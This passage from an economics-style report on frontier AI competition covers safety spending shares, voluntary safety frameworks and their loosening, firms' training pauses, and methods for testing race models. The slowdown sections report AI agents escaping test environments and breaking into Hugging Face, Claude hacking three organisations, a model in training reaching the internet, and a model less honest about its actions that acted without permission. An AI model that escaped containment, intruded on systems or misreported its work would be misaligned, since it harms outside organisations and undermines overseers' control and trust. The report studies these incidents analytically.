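Many race models assume that safety work sacrifices speed or profit. Work that a firm would do even if there were no risk of catastrophe doesn't involve that sacrifice, though it may lower the hazard h. The narrow definition is therefore the better match for the safety effort s that a firm trades against speed, but an estimate of h should also allow for work the firm would do anyway.

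On the narrow definition, the evidence supports a safety share of roughly 2% to 6%, whether we measure compute, staff or money. On the broadest definition, 20% or more is possible. "Modest" therefore seems right for Anthropic, and probably for OpenAI, since even a threefold undercount would leave most of the narrow estimates below 20%. The description is much less certain for Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms, for which we have no comparable compute figures. Without a consistent series over time, nobody outside the firms can tell whether the share has risen or fallen since 2022.

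## Why have most frontier firms adopted voluntary safety frameworks?

Every American firm near the frontier has published a safety framework, and no leading Chinese firm appears to have done so. Concern about the risks probably explains much of the earliest adoption, and government pressure probably explains most of the adoption that followed. Competition best explains why several firms have since weakened their promises.

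### Who has a framework

METR proposed voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, calling it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

Days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Z.ai from China. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

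They also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had done so by September 2024. Most of the others that kept the promise published around the time of the summit. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

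Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, making 20 signatories, of which 12 had a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks. Of the 13 companies that signed in Seoul without a framework, 7 had one by the end of 2025.

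Several of the 12 firms, such as G42 and Naver, have never been close to the capability record, so they matter little to a race model. All three firms within six months of the ECI record at the end of June 2026 have a framework. So do five of the seven that came that close on the day they released a model in the first half of the year, all but Moonshot and Z.ai. "Most frontier firms" is accurate at either cut-off, but a looser one that included more Chinese firms could make it false. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found frameworks at only five of the nine companies it graded, with none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

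The three Chinese companies in the index have signed a separate set of Chinese commitments, last updated in July 2025. Signatories agree to set "realistic safety risk baselines", test their systems for security flaws and protect their data. One of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic. Binding rules also require Chinese firms to remove and report unlawful content, but these rules are not aimed at catastrophic risks.

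### What a framework contains

METR compared the 12 frameworks and found nine common elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will stop people from stealing the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent users from misusing the model | 12 |
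| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop training | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it will make sure that tests show a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

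The most common threats in these frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

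OpenAI first runs automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and sometimes adds deeper ones, such as having outside experts try to draw out dangerous abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision.

Most thresholds are qualitative. xAI uses a numerical one, but it is lenient, since xAI accepts a model for release if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

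The conditions for halting matter most for a race model, because in them a firm promises to give up speed. By METR's counts, only 6 of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment, although the Seoul commitments called for both. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework had conditions for neither.

### How the promises became weaker

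In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

This clause is reasonable in that OpenAI prevents much less harm by holding back its own model if people can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But if several firms have similar clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, because each can reduce its safeguards to just above that developer's level. The rule against increasing overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a change meets the rule.

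Other firms also compare themselves with rivals. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to treat a model's security as adequate if it matched that of other models with similar capabilities.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its earlier policy required it to pause training if a model became too capable for the security it had in place. Version 3.0 replaced several such commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Now it commits only to considering a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors do. The new version also added some oversight. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals needs approval from its board and the trust that helps govern the company.

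Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. If they are right, four of the six companies whose frameworks had both halting conditions have since loosened them. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, had no model near the capability record in 2026.

Some revisions expanded the frameworks to cover more risks. Google DeepMind's newer versions cover manipulation and misalignment, and Meta's April 2026 version added loss of control. Firms now watch for more dangers but promise less about what they will give up if they find one.

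### Do firms keep promises like these?

The most thorough study of compliance covers an older set of promises, the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

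The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

A company could score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. This ambiguity matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep details private, so the 17% security score probably understates what they do. A high score does not show that the commitments worked, because a company may have planned the same work anyway. The White House set up no monitoring that could establish what companies did or whether the commitments caused it.

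Some promises to governments went unmet early on. In November 2023, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI safety institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the institute that access by late April 2024.

The evidence on the frameworks themselves is mainly about their wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, so the low scores are not surprising. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most firms could do much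 better with methods that already exist.

The widest gap was in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits that decision. A company that combined the best practices would have scored 75% there, but the median score was 20%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Other industries have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades, so immature science doesn't explain these low scores, which suggests that many of the gaps are a matter of choice.

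None of these studies tests whether a firm did what its framework required when a model reached a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for the model it assessed, OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Safeguards that apply at release can't reduce the risks of that earlier internal use.

### Why firms adopt frameworks but keep them loose

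A race model should match two facts about voluntary safety frameworks. First, all the American frontier firms published frameworks before any American law required it. Second, the firms' commitment is weak, since the frameworks leave them a lot of discretion and leading firms have loosened their most burdensome promises. A model in which firms can easily make announcements might reproduce the first fact. To reproduce the second, it must also let firms revise a promise with little penalty.

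Four explanations for adoption are common, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | When firms adopt | What they promise | How they revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | When the public is watching, such as around a summit | Visible steps that cost little | They weaken costly promises when attention fades |
| Pre-empting regulation | When and where lawmakers threaten to act | Roughly what a law would require | They weaken promises if the threat recedes |
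| Signal to rivals | Soon after one another | Limits that rivals can check, on condition that rivals do the same | They withdraw if rivals do not respond |
| Sincere concern | Before anyone demands it | Costly limits on their own conduct | They add protection as models become more dangerous |

Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul commitments, which supports the view that it acted out of sincere concern. But the evidence is ambiguous, because Anthropic had signed the White House commitments two months before publishing and already had governments' attention. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, which would be expected if the frameworks were signals to rivals, but also if the two firms didn't want to look less responsible than Anthropic.

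Caring about their reputations or relations with governments would explain why firms rushed to publish frameworks by the Paris summit deadline. A firm that acted only out of concern about safety would have had no reason to wait for a summit. But the eight signatories that never published a framework don't seem to have suffered much for it, so the reputational pressure can't have been very strong.

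Mistral does not fit the regulatory explanation well. As a European company, it faces some of the world's strictest AI rules, and it signed the Seoul commitments, but it has no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral's leaders tend to play down catastrophic risks, and this difference in belief explains the missing framework better than regulation does.

The content of the frameworks best fits the explanation that firms adopt them to protect their reputations. All 12 include the least demanding elements, such as a procedure for updates, but fewer include conditions for halting. Vague thresholds also make a poor signal to rivals, who can't tell whether the firm has kept its word. Sincere concern explains some of the differences between firms. Anthropic's leaders have warned about catastrophe more consistently than most of their rivals, and its framework ranked first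 in both assessments.

The revisions to these frameworks are the best evidence that competition matters. Firms tied their promises to what rivals do, as the signalling explanation predicts, and loosened those promises while their models became more capable. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies in several countries stopped under the same verifiable terms.

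The revisions show that the firms' original concern was not enough to make them keep an unconditional promise, but they don't show that it was insincere. A firm that believes its rivals are more reckless may drop a promise to pause because it thinks pausing alone would only put them in front. A firm that never meant to pause would also drop the promise once keeping it became burdensome, and its published text would look much the same.

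Regulation also seems to have influenced the revisions, though less simply than pre-emption predicts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for federal licensing in 2023, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI loosened its framework that year, after the threat of federal rules had receded. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated their frameworks in April 2026, as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

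### When adoption stopped being voluntary

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

The EU's code of practice is formally optional, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Illinois' SB 315 has similar provisions.

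Adoption was therefore voluntary from September 2023 to December 2025. Since then, the fact that a large American developer has a framework has been poor evidence of its motives. The commitments remain weak, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but largely lets them decide how strict those thresholds are.

The laws have already affected what firms write. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, which covers harms as small as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, close to the definition in California's SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses much more extreme risks. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's threshold.

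SB 53 punishes firms for breaking their own promises, which also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. The law may have contributed, but competition could explain the change equally well, and the fines are small for a firm of Anthropic's size. At the revenue run rate reported for the company in July 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity after a violation would probably worry it more.

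### The White House Accord

The latest voluntary promise came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

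- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

All six companies already had a framework, so the Accord added no new adopters. Its four layers include no capability threshold and no condition for stopping development or deployment. They do address the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, and companies that fully implemented the layers would face more outside scrutiny than most frameworks now provide.

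The Accord's timing is consistent with firms wanting to protect their reputations and to pre-empt regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duty, although the signatories accept that governments may later turn its measures into law.

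Signing together also reduces the competitive disadvantage of safety measures. A firm that is the only one paying for audits may fall behind, but it loses little ground to its main American rivals if they pay for similar ones. However, the Accord does not bind Chinese firms, and its signatories cannot make one another comply.

The audits could also differ a lot from firm to firm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, since a company that can choose both its auditor and the test has an incentive to choose easy ones.

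## When have frontier firms slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have held back a model or paused training at least nine times since 2022, seven of them in 2026. Each time, most of the firm's work continued, and no firm is known to have slowed down because a rival did.

| Dates | Firm | Trigger | What it held back | How long | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to Mar 2023 | Anthropic | Choice to do safety research first | Release of the first Claude | Almost a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
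| Aug 2022 to Mar 2023 | OpenAI | Planned testing | Release of GPT-4 | 7 months | No rival released an equal |
| Feb to June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos' hacking ability | General release of Mythos | About 4 months | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| July to Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Some training and risky research runs | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 |
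| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations | External cyber tests, riskier training | Several weeks | Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | A model in training got online | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Google announced Gemini 4 |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Poor results in its own tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Google released Gemini 4 models |
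| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models, full internal use of one | Not over by 30 Nov | Google released Gemini 4 models |
| Nov 2026 to Jan 2027 | Anthropic | No incident | Start of training for its next model | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### From GPT-4 to Mythos

The first two cases began before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months testing and adjusting it, though some of that was ordinary product development rather than delay. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It released Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

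No case in the next three years is as clear. OpenAI took almost four months to release o3 after announcing it, but the delay had several possible causes. In 2025 OpenAI also postponed an open-weight model for extra safety tests, though that model was not its best.

Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, relays an October post in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Outsiders can't check that claim, because Mythos Preview has no public ECI score. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

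### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart.

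The slowdown probably disrupted reinforcement learning most. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI paused it for the latest models it planned to release, but let some other research resume under stricter controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) put the reinforcement learning pause at two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

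Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a model in training that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* gives 20 September, which fits better with OpenAI announcing the pause on the 25th. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead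 linked the pause to agents' activity on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before the announcement. Training resumed on 1 October.

Days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone, but was less honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but customers waited only about a month longer for a successor.

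On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic moved well over 100 people to safety and security work and continued smaller-scale research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

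Some coverage confused this with a separate hold on releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The hold on releases has no fixed end and depends on better misuse filters. It doesn't cover everything Anthropic sells, since Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company kept updating Mythos and Fable during the hold.

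### Unilateral and partial, but not always brief

All nine slowdowns were unilateral. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer of 2026, but each did so after discovering break-ins by its own models. All nine were also partial. OpenAI's September pause covered the most activities, but only for its most capable models.

The pauses in training lasted from about a week to several weeks, and Anthropic's latest delay should last at least six weeks. Holds on releases have lasted much longer, up to almost a year. In the generic race model, a pause in training lowers a firm's speed, v, while a hold on a release mainly lowers its income, r, because the firm can keep using the model to build the next one.

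Only three of the nine slowdowns followed a security incident. In three others, Anthropic or OpenAI was concerned by what it learned about a model or its safeguards before a general release. The other three, GPT-4, the first Claude and Anthropic's November delay, had neither trigger. The slowdown that came closest to being triggered by a safety framework's threshold was in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger controls.

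Rivals kept releasing models during the slowdowns. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. This is weak evidence that rivals would refuse to match a pause, because they often heard about it late and couldn't have responded before then. OpenAI announced its summer pause on 18 August, four weeks after it first shut systems down, and Anthropic disclosed its delay to pretraining only in late October.

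The slowdowns also seem to have had little effect on the rankings. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and took the ECI lead by about 6 points. At the current rate of 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress comes to about half a point, six weeks to 1.6 and four months to 4.7. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. A 1.6-point loss is larger than Fable 5's initial lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, but well within the error band of a single ECI score, so the index is not precise enough to confirm that any of these pauses slowed a firm down.

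### Calls to slow down together

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and then launched xAI later that year. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. No released model passed GPT-4 on the ECI for another nine months, but firms were trying to catch up during that time rather than pausing.

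Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be very valuable with current models. If he is right, slowdowns should become more common as models improve, which fits the cluster of slowdowns in 2026. But more capable models also cause more incidents, which would produce the same cluster even if firms cared no more than before about using the time well.

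His proposal was much milder than the 2023 letter. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not want them to halt training. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to give evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Limiting the pace of progress would require agreement first among firms in democratic countries and then among governments. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed the related "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed the idea of pacing.

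At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. A firm gives up nothing by making such an offer until its rivals accept it. An executive who wants a joint pause would make the offer, but so would one who expects rivals to refuse and wants to look responsible. The offer is therefore much weaker evidence of willingness to slow down than an actual pause.

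*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief (Amodei 2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal limits on its speed. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. This should be a small burden, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. On the same day, OpenAI asked every frontier firm to promise not to build a superintelligence it couldn't control, but set no threshold or deadline.

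### Caution or convenience?

Sceptics can explain OpenAI's two training pauses as repairs, because a company whose agents have compromised its own systems would have to make repairs even if it had no rivals or fear of catastrophe. The repairs were incomplete at first. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities, though OpenAI may already have fixed some of them.

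But the repairs took time, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. This change could slow its research for much longer than the pauses did. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is also hard to explain as a repair, since OpenAI gave up a stronger model before any customer had used it. The commercial explanation is better, because customers dislike a model that misleads them and exceeds its instructions.

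Tech Trenches makes a similar case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November, and publicised the delay on 30 November. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

The delay was probably real. Anthropic mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes that something changed. November's releases are weak evidence of how much the delay hurt Anthropic, because a delay to pretraining affects models released months later. Anthropic has let METR and other evaluators work inside the company, and they could check future delays if Anthropic asked them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier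 Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts short-term disadvantages to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. That seems the fairest reading of both firms.

### The weakest of the six candidates

"Frontier firms occasionally slow down" is true, but it is the weakest candidate for a stylized fact. Six of the nine cases came within about four months of the Hugging Face incident, and they probably influenced one another. Counting those six as one episode leaves only four episodes, including the doubtful case of GPT-4. A list made at the end of 2025 would have had two cases, both of which ended in March 2023.

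The sample is also selective. All nine cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publicise their safety decisions more than most firms, and other firms may have delayed models without announcing it. Some pauses are mentioned only in passing. For example, IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had resumed limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. We also know little about cases where a firm found a problem and carried on. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, and the company doesn't appear to have paused training.

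A delay is also harder to define than a lead or a catch-up lag. It is the difference between what a firm did and what it would otherwise have done, and only the firm knows its original schedule. Firms can attribute a delay to caution when it had another cause, or hide a safety delay to avoid worrying investors.

OpenAI expects to need further pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Anthropic has said it will extend its own delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

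## How can a race model be tested against these facts?

We can test a race model by expressing each fact as a number with a margin of error and comparing it with the model's prediction. Some facts are much easier to match than others. Even a model in which a random firm sets each new capability record reproduces how often the firm with the top ECI score changes, but it gets the winners' shares badly wrong.

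### The procedure

1. Turn the fact into a statistic and choose a tolerance before working out the model's prediction. The tolerance should cover both measurement error and reasonable differences in definition.
2. Match each relevant variable in the model to something measurable.
3. Set aside any fact that the modeller used to choose the model's assumptions or parameters.
4. Derive the prediction with algebra, or simulate the model many times.
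5. Give a verdict. The model reproduces the fact if its prediction falls within the tolerance. It contradicts the fact if no plausible parameter values bring the prediction within the tolerance. It is silent if it has no variable that corresponds to the fact.

The table below applies the first two steps to the six facts.

| Fact | Statistic | Value to match | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
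| Short leads | Leader's margin over its nearest rival | At most about 8 points, or half a year | A capability level for each firm |
| Fast catch-up | Months until a follower matches the leader's old score | About 1.5 to 4 for the closest rivals, 4 to 8 for Chinese and open-weight models | Capability levels and calendar time |
| Few frontier firms | Firms within six months of the record | 3, or 2 to 5 allowing for error | Entry and exit |
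| Modest safety spending | Safety share, narrowly defined | 2% to 6% | A costly safety choice |
| Voluntary frameworks | Share of frontier firms with one, and how its promises change | Most firms, with weaker promises over time | Promises that firms can revise |
| Occasional slowdowns | Number of pauses and holds on releases | At least 9 since 2022, 7 of them in 2026 | A speed that firms can lower for a while |

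When modellers match a model's variables to real quantities, they can use a fact without noticing that it can no longer test the model. For example, many race models count steps instead of months. Since o1, a typical new record has raised the top score by 2 points, which takes about seven weeks at the current rate of progress, so a modeller might set one step equal to seven weeks. If the lead changes at every step, the model will then predict seven-week leads, but this isn't evidence for the model because the length of a step was taken from the data.

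Similarly, a model that fixes the number of firms from the start is silent about why so few lead.

A verdict can also depend on the model's parameters. If a model produces short leads only when followers copy quickly, the verdict should state that condition so that others can check separately how quickly followers copy.

### How economists tested a model of Intel and AMD

The best precedent is a study of computer processors. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) covers 48 quarters of competition between Intel and AMD, from 1993 to 2004. The two firms sold 95% of the processors in personal computers, and speed benchmarks measured the quality of their products directly.

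In the model, each firm chooses a price and an investment in research every quarter. Successful research raises the quality of its processor by one step of 20%. The chance of success is

χ = a·x / (1 + a·x)

where x is the investment and a is how efficiently the firm turns investment into progress. The odds of success, χ/(1 − χ), are therefore simply a·x. A firm that has fallen behind has a higher a, because it can learn from the leader. At the estimated values, being one step behind makes the odds of success 3.9 times as high for the same investment, and being four steps behind makes them 7.9 times as high.

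Goettler and Gordon estimated seven parameters by trying to match 15 statistics, which economists call moments. For each set of parameter values, they worked out the firms' best strategies, simulated the industry from its starting point in 1993, and compared the simulated averages with the real ones. They chose the values that gave the smallest overall mismatch, with more weight on the statistics measured more precisely. The table shows eight of the 15.

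| Statistic | Actual | Standard error | Model | Miss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's quality steps per quarter | 0.557 | 0.047 | 0.597 | 0.9 |
| AMD's quality steps per quarter | 0.610 | 0.079 | 0.602 | 0.1 |
| Average quality gap, Intel minus AMD | 1.257 | 0.239 | 1.352 | 0.4 |
| Share of quarters with Intel ahead or level | 0.833 | 0.054 | 0.929 | 1.8 |
| Intel's research spending / revenue | 0.114 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 3.3 |
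| AMD's research spending / revenue | 0.203 | 0.009 | 0.223 | 2.2 |
| Average Intel price | $219.70 | $5.90 | $206.20 | 2.3 |
| Average AMD price | $100.40 | $2.30 | $122.90 | 9.8 |

A formal test of all 15 statistics together rejected the model. Goettler and Gordon still considered the fit reasonable, since no model simple enough to solve can match a real industry exactly. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge which misses matter. The model's AMD price is wrong by almost ten standard errors, which matters a lot for a study of prices and less for a study of who leads. The model's share of quarters with Intel ahead or level is within two standard errors of the actual share, but the model has AMD ahead in only 7% of quarters, when it was really ahead in 17%. For a study of how often the lead changes, that miss matters more than the one on price.

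Two parts of their approach carry over well to AI. They matched research spending as a share of revenue because spending kept growing while the model assumed a market of fixed size. For the same reason, a race model should match the safety share instead of dollars spent on safety. They also worried that a model may have more than one equilibrium and reproduce a fact in one but contradict it in another.

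The third step of the procedure matters here too. Goettler and Gordon set the strength of learning from the leader largely to match the average quality gap, so the small gap in their simulations is not independent evidence for the model. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that this learning effect helps explain why neither firm ever got far ahead. The effect also predicts that laggards keep investing, which is a better test of this mechanism than the size of the gap. When Goettler and Gordon removed learning from a version with two identical firms, the firm behind gave up completely once it trailed by seven steps, when the leader's processor was about 3.6 times as fast. With learning, the firms were usually level or one step apart and took turns in the lead.

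### A worked example with the ECI records

Two toy models show how the procedure works for AI. In the permanent-leader model, one firm is always ahead. In the lottery model, each new record goes to one of three firms with equal probability, regardless of which firm holds the current record.

The data are the ECI records from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, counting several record models from one firm on the same day as a single release. This gives 21 records, two more than the table of leaders. One addition is Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. In Epoch AI's July data, Opus 4.6 beat the standing record by 0.8 points but scored 0.3 points less than GPT-5.3 Codex, so it counts as the record just before that model. The other is Claude Fable 5.1, which came out shortly before Astra and seems to have scored slightly higher than Fable 5. OpenAI set 14 of the 21 records, Anthropic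 5 and Google 2. The record moved to a different firm in 12 of the 20 steps from one record to the next.

The permanent-leader model predicts 0 changes of firm, so it contradicts the fact.

Under the lottery, the next record goes to a different firm with probability 2/3. Over 20 steps, the expected number of changes is 20 × 2/3 = 13.3, and the standard deviation, the typical variation due to chance, is √(20 × 2/3 × 1/3) = 2.1. The observed 12 changes are well within a tolerance of two standard deviations, so the lottery reproduces them.

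But the lottery also predicts that each firm will set about 7 records. A chi-square test compares this with the actual numbers by squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected number and adding the results:

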